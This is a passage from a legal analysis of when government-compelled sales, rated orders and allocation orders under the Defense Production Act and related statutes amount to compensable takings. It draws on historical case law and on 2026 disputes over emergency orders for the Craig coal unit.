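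The modern version, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code under *Industrial mobilization*, applies only in wartime or when war is imminent. Anyone who receives an order "is entitled to fair and just compensation", and the owner of a seized plant is entitled to "a fair and just rental." The president can seize a plant if its owner refuses to supply goods "at a reasonable price as determined by the head of such department." In practice, a company that disagrees with the official's price has to deliver the goods before disputing it.

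Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, now in the U.S. Code under the heading *Utilization of industry*, applies in peacetime as well as in war. It covers goods that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or for the nuclear weapons program. Its payment clause begins, "Fair and just compensation shall be paid by the United States", and applies both to goods supplied under an order and to rent for a seized plant. If the company and the government can't agree on a price, the company must still deliver, at whatever price it is later found to be entitled to.

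This clause could be very valuable to a supplier, because the supplier would only have to show that it supplied the goods under a section 18 order, not prove a taking.

It is unclear whether an ordinary rated order from the Pentagon counts as such an order. In January 1991, while the DPA had lapsed, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12742. The executive order, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, treats the DPA's priority rules as also implementing section 18 and similar laws "where appropriate." A supplier could therefore argue that a military order under those rules carries section 18's promise of payment.

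The government has two good replies to the supplier's argument. First, section 18 requires it to tell the company that the order is placed under that section, but the standard statement on a rated order mentions only national defense and the DPAS rules. Second, section 18 requires it to notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days of congressional session before placing an order worth more than $25 million. Agencies could hardly run a routine priority system that way. The supplier's argument is probably weak unless its order cites section 18.

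Section 18 also has a gap, because its payment clause covers orders and seizures under other subsections but not under subsection (h). That subsection lets the president require steel producers to reserve a percentage of their output for companies with military orders, and seize the mills of any producer that refuses. The requirement resembles a DPA allocation order because the steel goes to private buyers. Congress presumably expected those buyers to pay for the steel, but it is much harder to believe that Congress expected the government to run a seized mill without paying its owner.

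### Compelled services, and who pays for them

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a court can order a phone company, landlord or other person to give the government the information, facilities or technical help it needs for electronic surveillance, but the government must pay for that help "at the prevailing rate" (50 U.S.C. 1805). Congress used the same phrase in 2008 when it added section 702, which lets officials direct communications providers to help with surveillance of foreigners abroad.

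A "prevailing rate" standard works well when providers regularly charge for similar help. It is less useful when an engineer has to build a tool that nobody sells. DPAS has the same difficulty with products that have no comparable orders. A prevailing rate also pays for the help itself, and wouldn't obviously cover revenue lost when customers learn about the help and leave.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act handles compensation differently because the government usually isn't the customer. In an electricity emergency, the Energy Department can order a company to generate or deliver power. The affected companies are supposed to agree on terms among themselves. If they can't, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) may set terms that are "just and reasonable, including the compensation or reimbursement which should be paid."

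From May 2025, the department used this power to keep open aging power plants that their owners had decided to close. Consumers Energy, which owns the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, asked FERC to let it recover its costs. In August 2025, FERC allowed the regional grid operator to collect them from utilities across the northern and central parts of its territory. FERC also handled cost recovery for the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania. In both cases, the money was to come from electricity customers, not the Treasury.

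### The Craig takings argument

Two of the owners of a coal-fired unit in Craig, Colorado argued that this arrangement doesn't satisfy the Constitution. Tri-State, a nonprofit power cooperative, owns 24 percent of Craig Unit 1. Platte River, a utility owned by four Colorado communities, owns 18 percent. The unit was due to close by the end of 2025, and a valve failure on December 19 had already shut it down. On December 30, the department ordered the owners to make it available to run.

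The two utilities first raised the takings argument on January 29, 2026, as Utility Dive reported. In April, Tri-State and Platte River (2026) asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to set the order aside. They made the takings argument again in their July *Request for Rehearing*, after the order had been renewed twice. The Department of Energy had meanwhile rejected the first version in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026). It was ruling on a challenge to its own order, so its answer carries less weight than a court's would.

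The owners mainly claim that the government took control of the unit. They cite *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), in which the Supreme Court found a taking after the government seized coal mines during a wartime labor dispute. The department replied that officials in that case took possession of the mines and posted signs declaring them US property, whereas Craig's owners still possess and run their plant. The cases do differ in this way, but the order took away the owners' choice to stop running it.

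The owners also had to use coal and water that they had set aside for Craig's other two units. They compared this to *Horne*, the case about the raisin growers. The department answered that no coal had passed to the government, and that moving fuel between units was the owners' "internal operational decision." That description isn't convincing if, as the owners contend, they had no other readily available supply. But *Horne* is an imperfect match, because the raisin growers had to hand over their crop, while Craig's owners burned the coal to make electricity they could sell.

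On repairs, the department relied on *Union Bridge Co. v. United States* (1907), in which a company had to pay to alter a bridge because it obstructed shipping. The owners seem to have the stronger argument here, because the bridge company had to stop obstructing a waterway, while the owners had to repair and staff a plant they wanted to close.

The department also argued that the order is not a regulatory taking under the *Penn Central* test, because the extra operating costs fall far short of destroying the plant's economic value and utilities have to expect heavy regulation. The owners replied that nobody could have foreseen this use of section 202(c) when they planned the closure a decade earlier.

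The department said that even if there was a taking, FERC's process can provide just compensation, and doubts about full recovery are speculative. The owners object that the regional market guarantees generators certain startup and running costs but not their fixed costs, and that Tri-State accounts for about 52 percent of electricity demand in the western part of that market. If the order cost the unit's owners $10 million and the market refunded all of it by charging customers in proportion to demand, Tri-State would get back its $2.4 million share as an owner, but it and its members would pay $5.2 million in charges.

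The owners also argued that just compensation must come from the government, not from private ratepayers. They have little support for this, mainly one judge's concurring opinion and two trial-court decisions. An owner who received full value from other utilities' customers would struggle to show a loss. The complaint is much stronger when the owner's own members supply the money, as in the example.

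Another part of the Federal Power Act requires the United States to pay "just and fair compensation for the use of said property" if it takes over a licensed power project for reasons such as making munitions. Congress therefore distinguished between taking possession of a plant and ordering its owner to provide a service. That distinction helps the department explain the statute, but Congress can't settle by statute whether the Constitution treats the service order as a taking.

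A court ruling has since complicated the owners' position. On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit threw out the Campbell order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. The court found that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite frequent interventions that the statute doesn't support, according to *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026). *Implications of Michigan case for Craig coal unit* (Best) reports that the energy secretary had nevertheless issued another order for Craig by September 26.

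If the Craig orders are unlawful for the same reason, the owners have spent money obeying orders that the department had no power to issue. They argued in July that their right to recover costs shouldn't depend on whether the order was lawful. That seems fair, but takings claims usually assume a lawful order, so overturning the orders could make compensation harder to win.

Emergency orders can also reach electricity customers. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) announced an October 2026 order meant to reduce the risk of blackouts. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported that the order allowed "large-load customers", potentially including data centers, to be directed onto backup power if needed. A data center running its own generators has to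 pay for fuel and wear. It could ask FERC for reimbursement as an affected party, but its route to payment is less clear than a utility's because it doesn't normally have electricity rates on file there.

### What the missing clause in Title I implies

Title I can be read as expecting the government to pay through ordinary contracts and giving it no power to take property. The 1950 text gives this reading decent support. The priority power concerns "contracts or orders", which normally have a price. Title II, with its strict conditions and compensation procedure, would have had little purpose if Title I already let the president take the same property more easily. The list of statutes in *Youngstown* also fits this reading, although nobody in that case relied on Title I to seize the mills.

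Under this reading, Title I gives no power to take property, so an official who uses it to take property has exceeded the law. The company is then better placed to block the order than to win compensation.

The reading is also weaker than it first appears. Congress promised "fair and just compensation" for compulsory orders in 1916 and again in 1948, so it evidently didn't think that calling something an order settled the question of payment. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the 1916 power to place orders as enough to authorize a taking. Allocation under Title I doesn't depend on a contract. The president decides its terms and extent, and that power is broad enough to cover some orders that take property.

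The other reading is that Title I didn't need a compensation clause because the Constitution already requires payment wherever an order takes property. The case law strongly favors this reading. In *Jacobs v. United States* (1933), a government dam had repeatedly flooded private farmland, and the Supreme Court held that the owners didn't need a statutory promise of payment because the Fifth Amendment itself required it. In *Preseault v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1990), the Court held that owners can still seek compensation in the usual way under a statute unless Congress has clearly withdrawn that option. Title I contains no such withdrawal.

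But the constitutional duty to pay compensation arises only when there has been a taking. Not every rated order is a taking, and the Constitution doesn't give officials powers that Title I withholds.

The two readings are mostly compatible. The texts support the view that Congress expected payment by contract, especially for priority orders, and that Title I doesn't replace the lapsed power to requisition property outright. They give much weaker support to the idea that no Title I order, not even an allocation order, can ever take property, and almost none to the idea that the government may keep what it took and underpay the owner.

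A supplier is still worse off without a compensation clause. Under Title II, the circuit-board maker would have received most of the government's valuation while it disputed the rest. Under section 18, it could have disputed the price without proving a taking. Under Title I alone, it must first prove that a forced sale, for which it was paid, was a taking of its property.

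## When a compelled sale is a taking

Courts have sometimes found a taking even when the government had bought and paid for the goods. The Supreme Court did so in 1927 for a wartime tobacco order. In 1948 the Court of Claims, which then heard most money claims against the United States, did so for mandatory priority orders for silk. But the Supreme Court refused extra money to a copper company that had agreed to a price by letter. No published decision appears to have held that an order under Title I of the DPA was a taking. A supplier arguing that its rated order was a taking has to show that the order resembles the tobacco and silk orders more than the copper contract.

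### Copper by letter, tobacco by command

During the First World War, officials could place compulsory orders for war material under section 120 of the National Defense Act, but they also bought a great deal by ordinary agreement. Many sellers later sued for more money, and the courts had to decide whether each sale had been compulsory or voluntary.

The Supreme Court's *American Smelting and Refining Co. v. United States* (1922) arose from an order for 30,000 metric tons of copper for the French government. On March 28, 1918, the Army's Ordnance Department wrote that it was "prepared to procure" the copper at 23½ cents a pound, and asked the company to accept by letter until a formal contract followed. Two weeks later the company replied that it took pleasure in accepting. A federal committee had set the 23½-cent price for copper, and raised it to 26 cents on July 2. The company delivered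 about 20.5 million pounds after that date and sued for the extra 2½ cents a pound, or $512,515.50.

The company argued that it had been obeying the statute, despite the wording of the letters, and that the statute entitled it to a fair price at the time of delivery. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that it might have been yielding to the law "in a general way." But if it wanted to rely on its legal rights, he wrote, "it should have saved the question of the price," and it had been content with the offer. The government had also told the company that it couldn't pay until the company accepted in writing, which a compulsory order wouldn't have required. The company later refused several times to sign the formal contract and finally signed under protest, but the letters had already created a contract.

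In *L. Vogelstein & Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court rejected a copper dealer's claim for more than the market price. The dealer had 12.5 million pounds left from stock that had cost it an average of nearly 26.9 cents a pound, and the government paid 23½ cents. The dealer asked the Court to send the case back for findings on its claims that it had protested and had supplied the copper under mandatory orders. The Court refused because the dealer would lose even if both claims were true. The government had paid the market price, and an owner's costs don't determine what its property is worth, so the dealer had to bear the loss just as it would have kept the gain if it had bought the copper for less.

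The dealer also argued that 23½ cents was only a price dictated by the government. The Court disagreed because that price had prevailed throughout the period and the man who controlled the company had helped choose the committee that put it into effect. In *Vogelstein*, the Court decided how much the dealer should receive, but not whether the dealer had made a contract or lost its property to a taking.

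Four years later, the Supreme Court decided that question in *Liggett & Myers Tobacco Co. v. United States* (1927). In August 1918 the Navy sent the company an order for tobacco products and told it that compliance was obligatory, that it must fill the order "in any event," and that commercial orders must not interfere. The Navy listed provisional prices and promised a reasonable profit. It would set the final price later, and whichever side owed money would pay the difference. The company signed the order as "accepted subject to the conditions" and returned it.

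The Court of Claims valued the tobacco at $483,504.30. The Navy had paid $423,893.96 on account, so the court awarded the remaining $59,610.34. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the parties disagreed only about interest. The government ordinarily owed no interest on a contract debt unless a statute or the contract provided for it. But if the Navy had taken the tobacco by eminent domain (the power to take property for public use), just compensation had to include an amount for the delay in payment.

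The Court held that the Navy's order was a taking. The Navy had not asked for the company's consent or consulted it about quantity, price, or the time and place of delivery. The Court presumed that the government would have seized the plant if the company had refused, so the company's signature was only "the expression of purpose to obey." The ruling covered tobacco the company had not yet made as well as its existing stock. This matters for rated orders because many of them are for future production.

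### The silk orders of 1941

The closest case to a DPA order concerns raw silk, nearly all of which came from Japan before the Second World War. On July 26, 1941, President Roosevelt barred trade with Japan, and officials restricted the silk already in the country. A week later they set a ceiling price of $3.08 a pound for the standard grade and stopped all processing without a permit. On October 16 they required every owner to sell, on request, to parachute contractors or to the Defense Supplies Corporation, a government agency. In December the agency ordered the entire stock of all known holders, using a form that carried the priority rating A-10 and described acceptance as mandatory.

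Nine silk owners sued in *Edward P. Stahel & Co. v. United States* (Court of Claims, 1948). They had received $3.08 a pound and wanted a price based on the last day of free trading, when silk sold for $3.57. The government replied that priority orders were general rules and that it wasn't liable for harm they caused individuals.

The court held that the government took the silk on October 16, when the duty to sell began. Officials had required the owners to sell the silk for the government's purposes and forbidden them to use it for anything else. If that were not a taking, the court reasoned, the constitutional right would be "contingent upon the form" the government chose. Before that day, no statute directly authorized officials to take such property by eminent domain, and the court thought they had used the priority system because it was available.

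The owners lost on price. The court found $3.08 fair because silk had sold for more than that in only four months between September 1930 and June 1941, and because the price jump in the last week of July was extraordinary. Judge Whitaker dissented and would have used $3.57, but he agreed that there was a taking on October 16.

The owners still recovered interest from October 16 until the government paid them, plus the cost of storing and handling silk that the government had taken but not yet collected. The awards ranged from $201 to $32,786.10 and totaled about $50,000. The owners could recover these sums only because the court found a taking.

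The Federal Circuit, which now hears appeals in most money claims against the government, has treated the decisions of its predecessor, the Court of Claims, as binding since 1982. *Stahel* could therefore be very useful to a supplier if no later decision has undercut it and the supplier can overcome one difference in the facts. The silk owners could sell only to the government's chosen buyers, while a circuit-board maker with a rated order for 1,000 boards can sell the rest of its output to anyone once it has scheduled the government's boards.

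The government would say that this makes the rated order a rule about scheduling. The company can answer that it has no such freedom over the 1,000 boards. If it needs boards from its existing stock to meet the deadline, it has to deliver them to the government rather than sell them to anyone else. That answer seems good for finished inventory. It is less persuasive for boards that don't exist yet, although *Liggett & Myers* gives the company some support there too.

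The DPA dates from 1950, two years after *Stahel*, and its case law doesn't fill the gap. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the best-known modern dispute over losses from rated orders, the manufacturers wanted the government to cover the cost of injury lawsuits. The newest cases are about state law. In July and August 2026, two federal judges in California ruled on disputes over a DPA order that Sable Offshore, an oil company, had obtained to restart a pipeline system. Goldberg reported in *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (2026) that one judge held that the Act can override state laws. The other dismissed Sable's suit over county permits, partly because the company had shown no contracts that would have to wait behind prioritized ones. Neither ruling is reported to have dealt with compensation, which is unsurprising because Sable had asked for the order.

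Still, the government took a position in the Sable dispute that could hurt it in a takings case. The Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch, concluded in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) that the president can use Title I to compel production as well as to distribute goods that already exist. It reasoned that the power to allocate "services" covers the effort needed to produce something. The more firmly government lawyers argue that Title I can make an unwilling company produce, the harder it will be for them to describe the resulting sale as an ordinary purchase.

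### How to tell a contract from a taking

The most important fact in these cases is whether the seller was free to refuse. A sale isn't a taking merely because the government had the power to compel it. Section 120 was in force when American Smelting accepted the copper order, but the company still lost because the letters it received were an offer. By the same reasoning, a company that sells boards to the Pentagon under an ordinary contract can't call the sale a taking just because an official could have issued a rated order.

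A supplier generally has to accept a rated order, just as Liggett & Myers had to accept the Navy's tobacco order. But many companies that receive rated orders competed for the contract knowing it would carry a rating. They chose the sale, and the rating dictates only which work they do first. The argument for a taking is much stronger when the company did not seek the order and would have turned it down.

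It also seems to matter whether the seller had any real part in settling the price. In *Liggett & Myers* the Navy left the final price open and kept the right to set it, while American Smelting agreed to a definite figure. But a taking doesn't require an open price. The silk owners knew exactly what they would receive, and when several asked for $3.70 a pound, or for the benefit of any later increase, the government refused. A company that receives a rated order and charges the government its own list price has some part in settling the price, even if it has no choice about the sale.

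**Protest** is less important than *American Smelting* might suggest. Holmes faulted the company there for not reserving the question of price when it accepted, in a letter that looked like a voluntary agreement. The opinion in *Liggett & Myers* mentions no protest, and the company won. In *Stahel*, three of the nine owners had never joined a protest and two had signed forms that didn't mention compulsion. All nine won interest because the duty to sell applied whether or not their forms mentioned it.

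A prompt protest is an easy way for a company to protect itself, because its written acceptance of a rated order will be the main evidence of what it agreed to. The company could write that it is accepting because the rules require it to, that it disputes the price, and that it reserves any claim for more. The silk owners' lawyers sent a similar letter in January 1942. A company that replies with thanks and signs a contract at the stated price will have trouble arguing later that it agreed only because it had to.

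The harder cases are those in which officials threaten to use a compulsory power and the company then signs a negotiated contract, as General Motors did with its ventilators. In *United States v. Bethlehem Steel* (1942), the leading case on wartime bargaining, the government instead claimed to be the victim. It argued that it had needed ships so badly that it had to accept Bethlehem's terms in 13 contracts signed in 1917 and 1918. The ships cost Bethlehem about $109 million to build, and it claimed profits of about $24 million, or a little more than 22 percent of cost. Much of that profit came from a clause that gave Bethlehem half of any saving below the estimated cost.

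The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. Experienced negotiators had represented both sides, and each side had tried to get the best deal it could. The government could also have commandeered the shipyards, or ordered Bethlehem to build the ships at a price set by the president and left the company to sue for more. Bethlehem had offered to let the general manager of the government's shipping corporation fix the terms, but the government's negotiators refused because they preferred a contract.

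Dissenting in *United States v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.*, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the power to seize Bethlehem's yards was "an empty weapon" for bargaining, because the government needed the company's organization and couldn't force skilled people to work well for it.

Government lawyers can cite *Bethlehem Steel* against a supplier that signed a contract during a crisis. If urgent need didn't release the government from a price it disliked, urgency alone shouldn't release a company either. But the case doesn't establish that a company's consent is always real. The Supreme Court described the power to commandeer as a bargaining weapon that would be "difficult for any company to resist," and it treated a compulsory order as an alternative to a contract. A company that signed because an official had already drafted such an order is in a very different position from a government that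 chose not to issue one.

In practice, the company would probably still lose if it had negotiated over the price and won some concessions, because courts don't like to reopen a bargain between well-advised parties. A company worried about this would do better to decline the contract, wait for the compulsory order, and fill it under protest. Few companies will want to do this to a major customer, which may be one reason there are so few cases.

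### Price controls and the freedom not to sell

Government lawyers can also rely on wartime price-control cases. In each, an owner received less than they would have on the open market and recovered no compensation for the difference.

*Highland v. Russell Car & Snow Plow Company*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1929, began when a coal seller sued a manufacturer of railroad snowplows. In late 1917 the seller had charged $3.60 a ton, and then $4.05. The president had fixed the price at $2.00 and raised it to $2.45 in late October. The seller sued for the price he had charged, arguing that Congress couldn't fix prices without compensating people who could have sold for more.

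The Court upheld the fixed price. The wartime Lever Act didn't require anyone to sell, so the seller "was free to keep his coal," although the government might then have seized it. The seller also never claimed the coal was worth more than the official price. The Court concluded that he had lost only the chance to get more for his coal than it was worth.

*Highland* helps the government less than it first appears to. The Court compared the fixed price with the just compensation the seller would have received in a seizure, and nothing showed that a seizure would have brought him more. It didn't hold that the government could seize the coal and pay less than its value. A rated order corresponds to the seizure in this comparison because the order is what removes the owner's choice to keep the goods.

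During the Second World War, the Supreme Court put more weight on the freedom not to sell. The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 let an administrator set maximum prices and rents. Section 4(d) provided that nothing in the Act required anyone to sell a commodity or offer a home for rent. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), Massachusetts meat dealers convicted of selling beef above the maximum price said that the limit would have forced them to operate at a loss. The Supreme Court answered that they didn't have to sell. It contrasted them with a public utility, which has a legal duty to serve its customers. (Most of the case was about whether the dealers could challenge the price rules at a criminal trial.)

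The Supreme Court decided *Bowles v. Willingham* on the same day. An official had proposed to reduce the rents on Mrs. Willingham's three apartments in Macon, Georgia, to the level that prevailed in April 1941, before defense work had pushed rents up. The Court wrote that the case didn't involve a taking, citing section 4(d), which left her free to keep the apartments off the rental market. It added that a regulation isn't unconstitutional just because it reduces the value of property.

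The Supreme Court followed this reasoning in *FCC v. Florida Power Corp.* (1987). The government had sharply cut the rent that an electric utility could charge cable companies for attaching wires to its poles. The Court found no physical taking, because the law didn't require the utility to let the cable companies onto its poles.

Under a rated order, the company has no such choice. The meat dealers could stop selling beef and Mrs. Willingham could leave her apartments empty, but a board maker that stores its boards and ignores a rated order could face prosecution or an injunction. If owners lost the price-control cases because they were free not to sell, those cases can't show that a forced sale is only regulation. The Court repeatedly noted that nobody had been forced to sell, which suggests that a forced sale is more than regulation.

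Once an order arrives, a company must fill it before leaving the business, so the government would have a weak argument that the company is free to leave. The Supreme Court also rejected a similar argument in *Horne*, where the government suggested that raisin growers could have sold their grapes for another use.

The price-control cases are still relevant to how much the government must pay. A company whose goods are subject to a genuine market-wide ceiling couldn't legally have sold them for more, so a court may treat the ceiling as their value. In *Stahel*, the Court of Claims agreed with the owners that the government may not set a ceiling to reduce what it will later pay for the property, but it found no such purpose. Because of the DPA's ban on price controls, a supplier today can usually cite prices from an uncontrolled market.

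### The argument that a rated order is regulated commerce

The government can argue that a company that receives the market price under a rated order hasn't lost property within the meaning of the Fifth Amendment. The board maker produces boards to sell, and it has sold some at the price it charges everyone else. It has lost only the freedom to choose its customer.

The law restricts that freedom in many other ways. Railroads have long had to carry freight for anyone who pays the standard rate, and electric utilities have to serve every household in their territory. If a utility complains, courts ask whether its rates are so low overall that they confiscate its investment, rather than treating each delivery of electricity as a separate taking. In *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States* (1964), the Supreme Court rejected the takings claim of a motel owner whom the Civil Rights Act required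 to rent rooms to Black guests. The DPAS price rule works much like a ban on discrimination against the government.

If every rated order that a supplier had to accept were a taking, the government would be using eminent domain hundreds of thousands of times a year to buy bolts, radios and jet fuel, and each purchase could lead to a constitutional claim. Congress surely didn't think it was creating such a system, since it put the power to requisition property in a separate title.

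This position is strongest for a routine order at a published price, but the comparison with utilities and motels has a weakness. The government tells a utility to serve the public and a motel to serve other private people, but under a rated order from the Pentagon it obtains the goods for itself. That is hard to describe as regulating a trade between others, and it is close to what the Fifth Amendment was written to cover. The utility also entered a business with a known duty to serve, often in return for a monopoly, which the board maker has never had.

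### The argument that it is a taking already paid for

The other position starts from the text of the Fifth Amendment, which allows the government to take property but requires it to pay. Payment makes a taking lawful, so it can't also mean that no taking occurred. A homeowner who is paid full value for a house in the path of a highway has still lost the house to eminent domain. By the same logic, officials who make a company hand over its boards have taken them, and the only remaining question is whether the government paid enough.

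*Liggett & Myers* and *Stahel* directly support treating a compelled sale as a taking. In both cases the government called its demand an order and paid the company, and the company signed a form. Both courts focused on whether the company could have refused rather than on the paperwork. *Stahel*, which involved silk, is especially helpful because the court found a taking even though the government used a priority rating and paid what the court considered full value.

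On this view, the number of rated orders isn't alarming, because the government would owe extra money only where it had underpaid. If it pays the market price on time, the claim is worth nothing and no sensible company will bring it. *Vogelstein* shows that a court can assume a taking in such a case and decide only whether the price was right.

This position doesn't fit a company that competed for the contract, and it fits poorly where the order calls mainly for work. If a rated order requires six months of engineering, the company supplies labor and factory time as well as goods, and the government hasn't appropriated anything that existed when the order arrived. *Liggett & Myers* extends to goods that a company had yet to make, but they were of a kind it already made and sold. The Court also relied partly on the government's power to seize the plant of a company that refused, which Title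 I doesn't provide. That difference shouldn't matter much, because the threat of prison is also an effective way to make a company comply.

The second position better fits an uninvited rated order that a company accepts only because it must. The price-control cases depend on a freedom that the company lacks, and the two decisions with the most similar facts both found a taking. Companies seek out or negotiate far more orders than they are forced to accept, and in those cases a court would probably find a contract and not reach the constitutional question.

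### When the answer changes what the company is owed

If the government promptly pays the full market price, the company gets nothing more under either position. The positions differ most when the price is below market value. For example, Commerce might direct a company to supply 1,000 boards at $300 each when other buyers are paying $400. If this is a taking, the company is owed $100 a board, or $100,000, however large or profitable it is. If it is regulation, a court would apply the *Penn Central* factors and compare the loss with the value of the whole business. For a company worth $50 million, the loss is 0.2 percent, and the claim would almost certainly fail.

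A company that is unwilling to sell gets no premium for its unwillingness, because fair market value assumes a willing seller. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), after the War Department requisitioned a company's black pepper. The company argued that it should be paid for losing the option, which the price-control law had left it, to hold the pepper until prices rose. The Court held that the ceiling price was enough compensation.

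A finding of a taking therefore helps an unwilling seller only if the property was worth more than the government paid. That could easily happen with something that has no regular market, such as a specialized test machine that the board maker built for itself and has never offered for sale. A court has to value the machine, however difficult that is, if the order to hand it over is a taking, but it may never consider the machine's value as a separate question if the order is regulation. The owner can't veto the sale in either case. A company that objects to the sale itself, rather than mainly to the price, has to challenge the order as unlawful.

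If a company accepted an order without protest, the result depends on which earlier case its paperwork resembles. If the court finds that the company agreed to a price, it will follow *American Smelting* and hold the company to that price, even if the market rises before delivery. In that case, the difference between the agreed price and the market price of the copper was more than half a million dollars. If the court finds that the company was obeying an order, it will follow *Liggett & Myers* and value the goods itself. The wording of a supplier's acceptance therefore matters more than it may appear to, particularly when prices are rising quickly or the final price is still open.

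Delay in payment also used to matter a good deal. The only question before the Supreme Court in the tobacco case was whether the company should receive interest, and interest was the silk owners' main gain. Modern statutes now require the government to pay interest on most late invoices and on successful contract claims, so a supplier with an ordinary contract is better protected than Liggett & Myers was. Storage costs could still matter. If an order requires a company to hold finished boards for the government for four months, and the price doesn't cover storage, *Stahel* supports a claim for that cost on the ground that the boards already belonged, in effect, to the government.

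## Allocation orders that redirect or restrict a company's output

A rated order gives a company a buyer and a price, but an allocation order may give it neither. Commerce could tell the circuit-board maker to keep a production line free for orders that haven't arrived, to ship its boards to a drone manufacturer instead of a carmaker, or to stop making a product altogether. The company could lose as much as it would in a forced sale, but it would have more trouble identifying anything the government had taken. The Supreme Court has ruled for owners in some similar cases and against them in others, depending mostly on what happened to the property and who ended up with it.

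### Set-asides, directives and allotments

The DPAS rules, in eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, provide for three types of allocation order:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place.
- A directive makes a company do something or stop doing it. It can cut production of an item, for example, or divert materials from one use to another.
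- An allotment caps how much of a material, service or facility may go to a specific use.

Commerce may allocate only if priority ratings wouldn't bring in enough supply, or if relying on them would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. It must first write a plan that covers the effect on civilian buyers. It must also spread the burden equitably among suppliers and not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Each order needs start and end dates. Commerce can bind a whole class of companies by publishing an order in the Federal Register, even if it doesn't send the order to each company.

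The rules list grounds on which a company may reject a rated order, but they have no such list for allocation orders. A company that can't fully comply with an allocation order must tell Commerce immediately, explain why, and keep complying as far as it can until Commerce changes or cancels the order.

The equitable-distribution rule could matter in a takings case as well as in a challenge to the order itself. Under the *Penn Central* test, a burden that falls evenly on an industry looks like ordinary regulation. A company that Commerce had singled out would have a stronger takings claim, though it would still be hard to win.

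Agencies have rarely used the allocation power in recent decades. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to stop companies from exporting certain respirators, surgical masks and gloves without its approval. An exporter kept its masks and could sell them in the United States, but lost any higher price foreign buyers would have paid.

### A price ceiling without a floor

Section 700.35(b) bars a company from discriminating against an allocation order. The company may not charge higher prices for what the order covers, or impose terms different from those it had "prior to receiving the allocation order."

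The rule for rated orders compares the government's price with the price of comparable unrated orders, so both can rise together. The allocation rule instead refers to an earlier date. Suppose the board maker charges $400 in March, when Commerce directs it to supply a drone manufacturer, and a shortage pushes the market price to $550 by June. On the most natural reading, the company must keep charging the drone manufacturer $400. The wording leaves some room for the company to argue that the date applies only to its other terms, and that "higher prices" means higher than it charges everyone else in June.

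This makes the allocation rule harder to reconcile with the DPA's ban on price controls. When the Energy Department's lawyer defended the 2001 gas orders, he didn't think the Act permitted a return to prices from two years earlier. But a price that was current when an allocation order began could be two years old before the order ends.

The rule also limits what the company can charge but doesn't guarantee that a buyer will pay that much. If the drone manufacturer offers only $360, nothing in section 700.35 lets the company insist on $400 or reject the order because the buyer won't meet its regular terms.

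Some allocation orders involve no sale. Suppose a set-aside reserves capacity for 1,000 boards a month for three months, but rated orders arrive for only 1,800 boards. If the company could have sold the other 1,200 at a profit of $100 each, it has lost $120,000, and the DPAS rules don't require anyone to compensate it. To recover the money, the company would have to show that reserving the capacity was a taking.

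### Coal sent to other buyers

During the First World War, the Lever Act let the president fix coal prices and regulate who received the coal. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Morrisdale Coal Co. v. United States* (1922), a company had contracts to sell coal at $4.50 a ton from June through November 1918, covering more than its mines produced in that period. It had to sell coal to other private buyers at a lower, fixed price. The company alleged that the Fuel Administration had "requisitioned" the coal, and sued the United States for its loss.

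The Court of Claims dismissed the case on the company's own allegations, and the Supreme Court affirmed. Justice Holmes wrote that the government hadn't taken the coal by making a rule about its sale. He reasoned that lawmakers don't implicitly promise to cover the losses people suffer by obeying the law. In his view, a company required to sell property to a third party for too little should refuse to obey rather than sue the government.

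The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Pine Hill Coal Co., Inc. v. United States* (1922) on the same day as *Morrisdale*. The Lever Act promised just compensation if the president took over a coal company's plant or business, and it also mentioned disputes over "the prices so fixed." Pine Hill argued that these words let it recover from the government when the fixed price was too low. The Court refused to read them as requiring the Treasury to pay for coal that private customers had bought. In 1923 it rejected another coal company's appeal in a single sentence citing *Morrisdale*.

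*Morrisdale* is a serious problem for a company whose output the government redirects to another private buyer. Suppose a carmaker has agreed to buy 10,000 boards at $450 each, and Commerce orders the board maker to sell them to the drone manufacturer at $400 instead. The board maker loses $500,000, and under *Morrisdale* the government owes it nothing. The gas companies that had to supply Pacific Gas & Electric in 2001 were in a similar position. If the utility had gone bankrupt without paying them, government lawyers would very likely have cited *Morrisdale* first.

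### Water diverted from a paper mill

Nine years after *Morrisdale*, in *International Paper*, Holmes wrote an opinion in favor of an owner. The company ran a mill at Niagara Falls and held a right to draw water from a power company's canal. In December 1917, the Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity the power company could produce with the canal's water. To produce as much as possible, the power company had to stop supplying water to the mill. The mill lost all its water from February to November 1918, while the electricity went to private companies doing war work.

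The government argued that it had dealt only with the power company, and that the paper company had merely lost the benefit of a contract. The Court disagreed because New York law treated the right to the water as real property. The government had ordered that all the water the mill used be diverted, and Holmes found it hard to see what more the government could have done to take that use.

The mill won even though the government never ran the canal or used the water. If the mill had held only a contract to buy electricity, it would probably have lost, as a steel buyer did in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). A business that leases computing capacity would face the same question if officials gave that capacity to someone else.

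*International Paper* is most useful to a company that owns a distinct resource and loses all of it. For example, a directive might send a manufacturer's entire stockpile of a rare metal to a missile contractor. The government could argue that the Secretary of War in that case used the word "requisitions" and promised payment, while a DPA directive does neither. That argument is weak if the directive has the same practical effect, because the constitutional duty to pay doesn't depend on a promise. A company that loses only part of its supply, or has to wait for it, can rely on the case less easily.

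### Gold mines closed for the war

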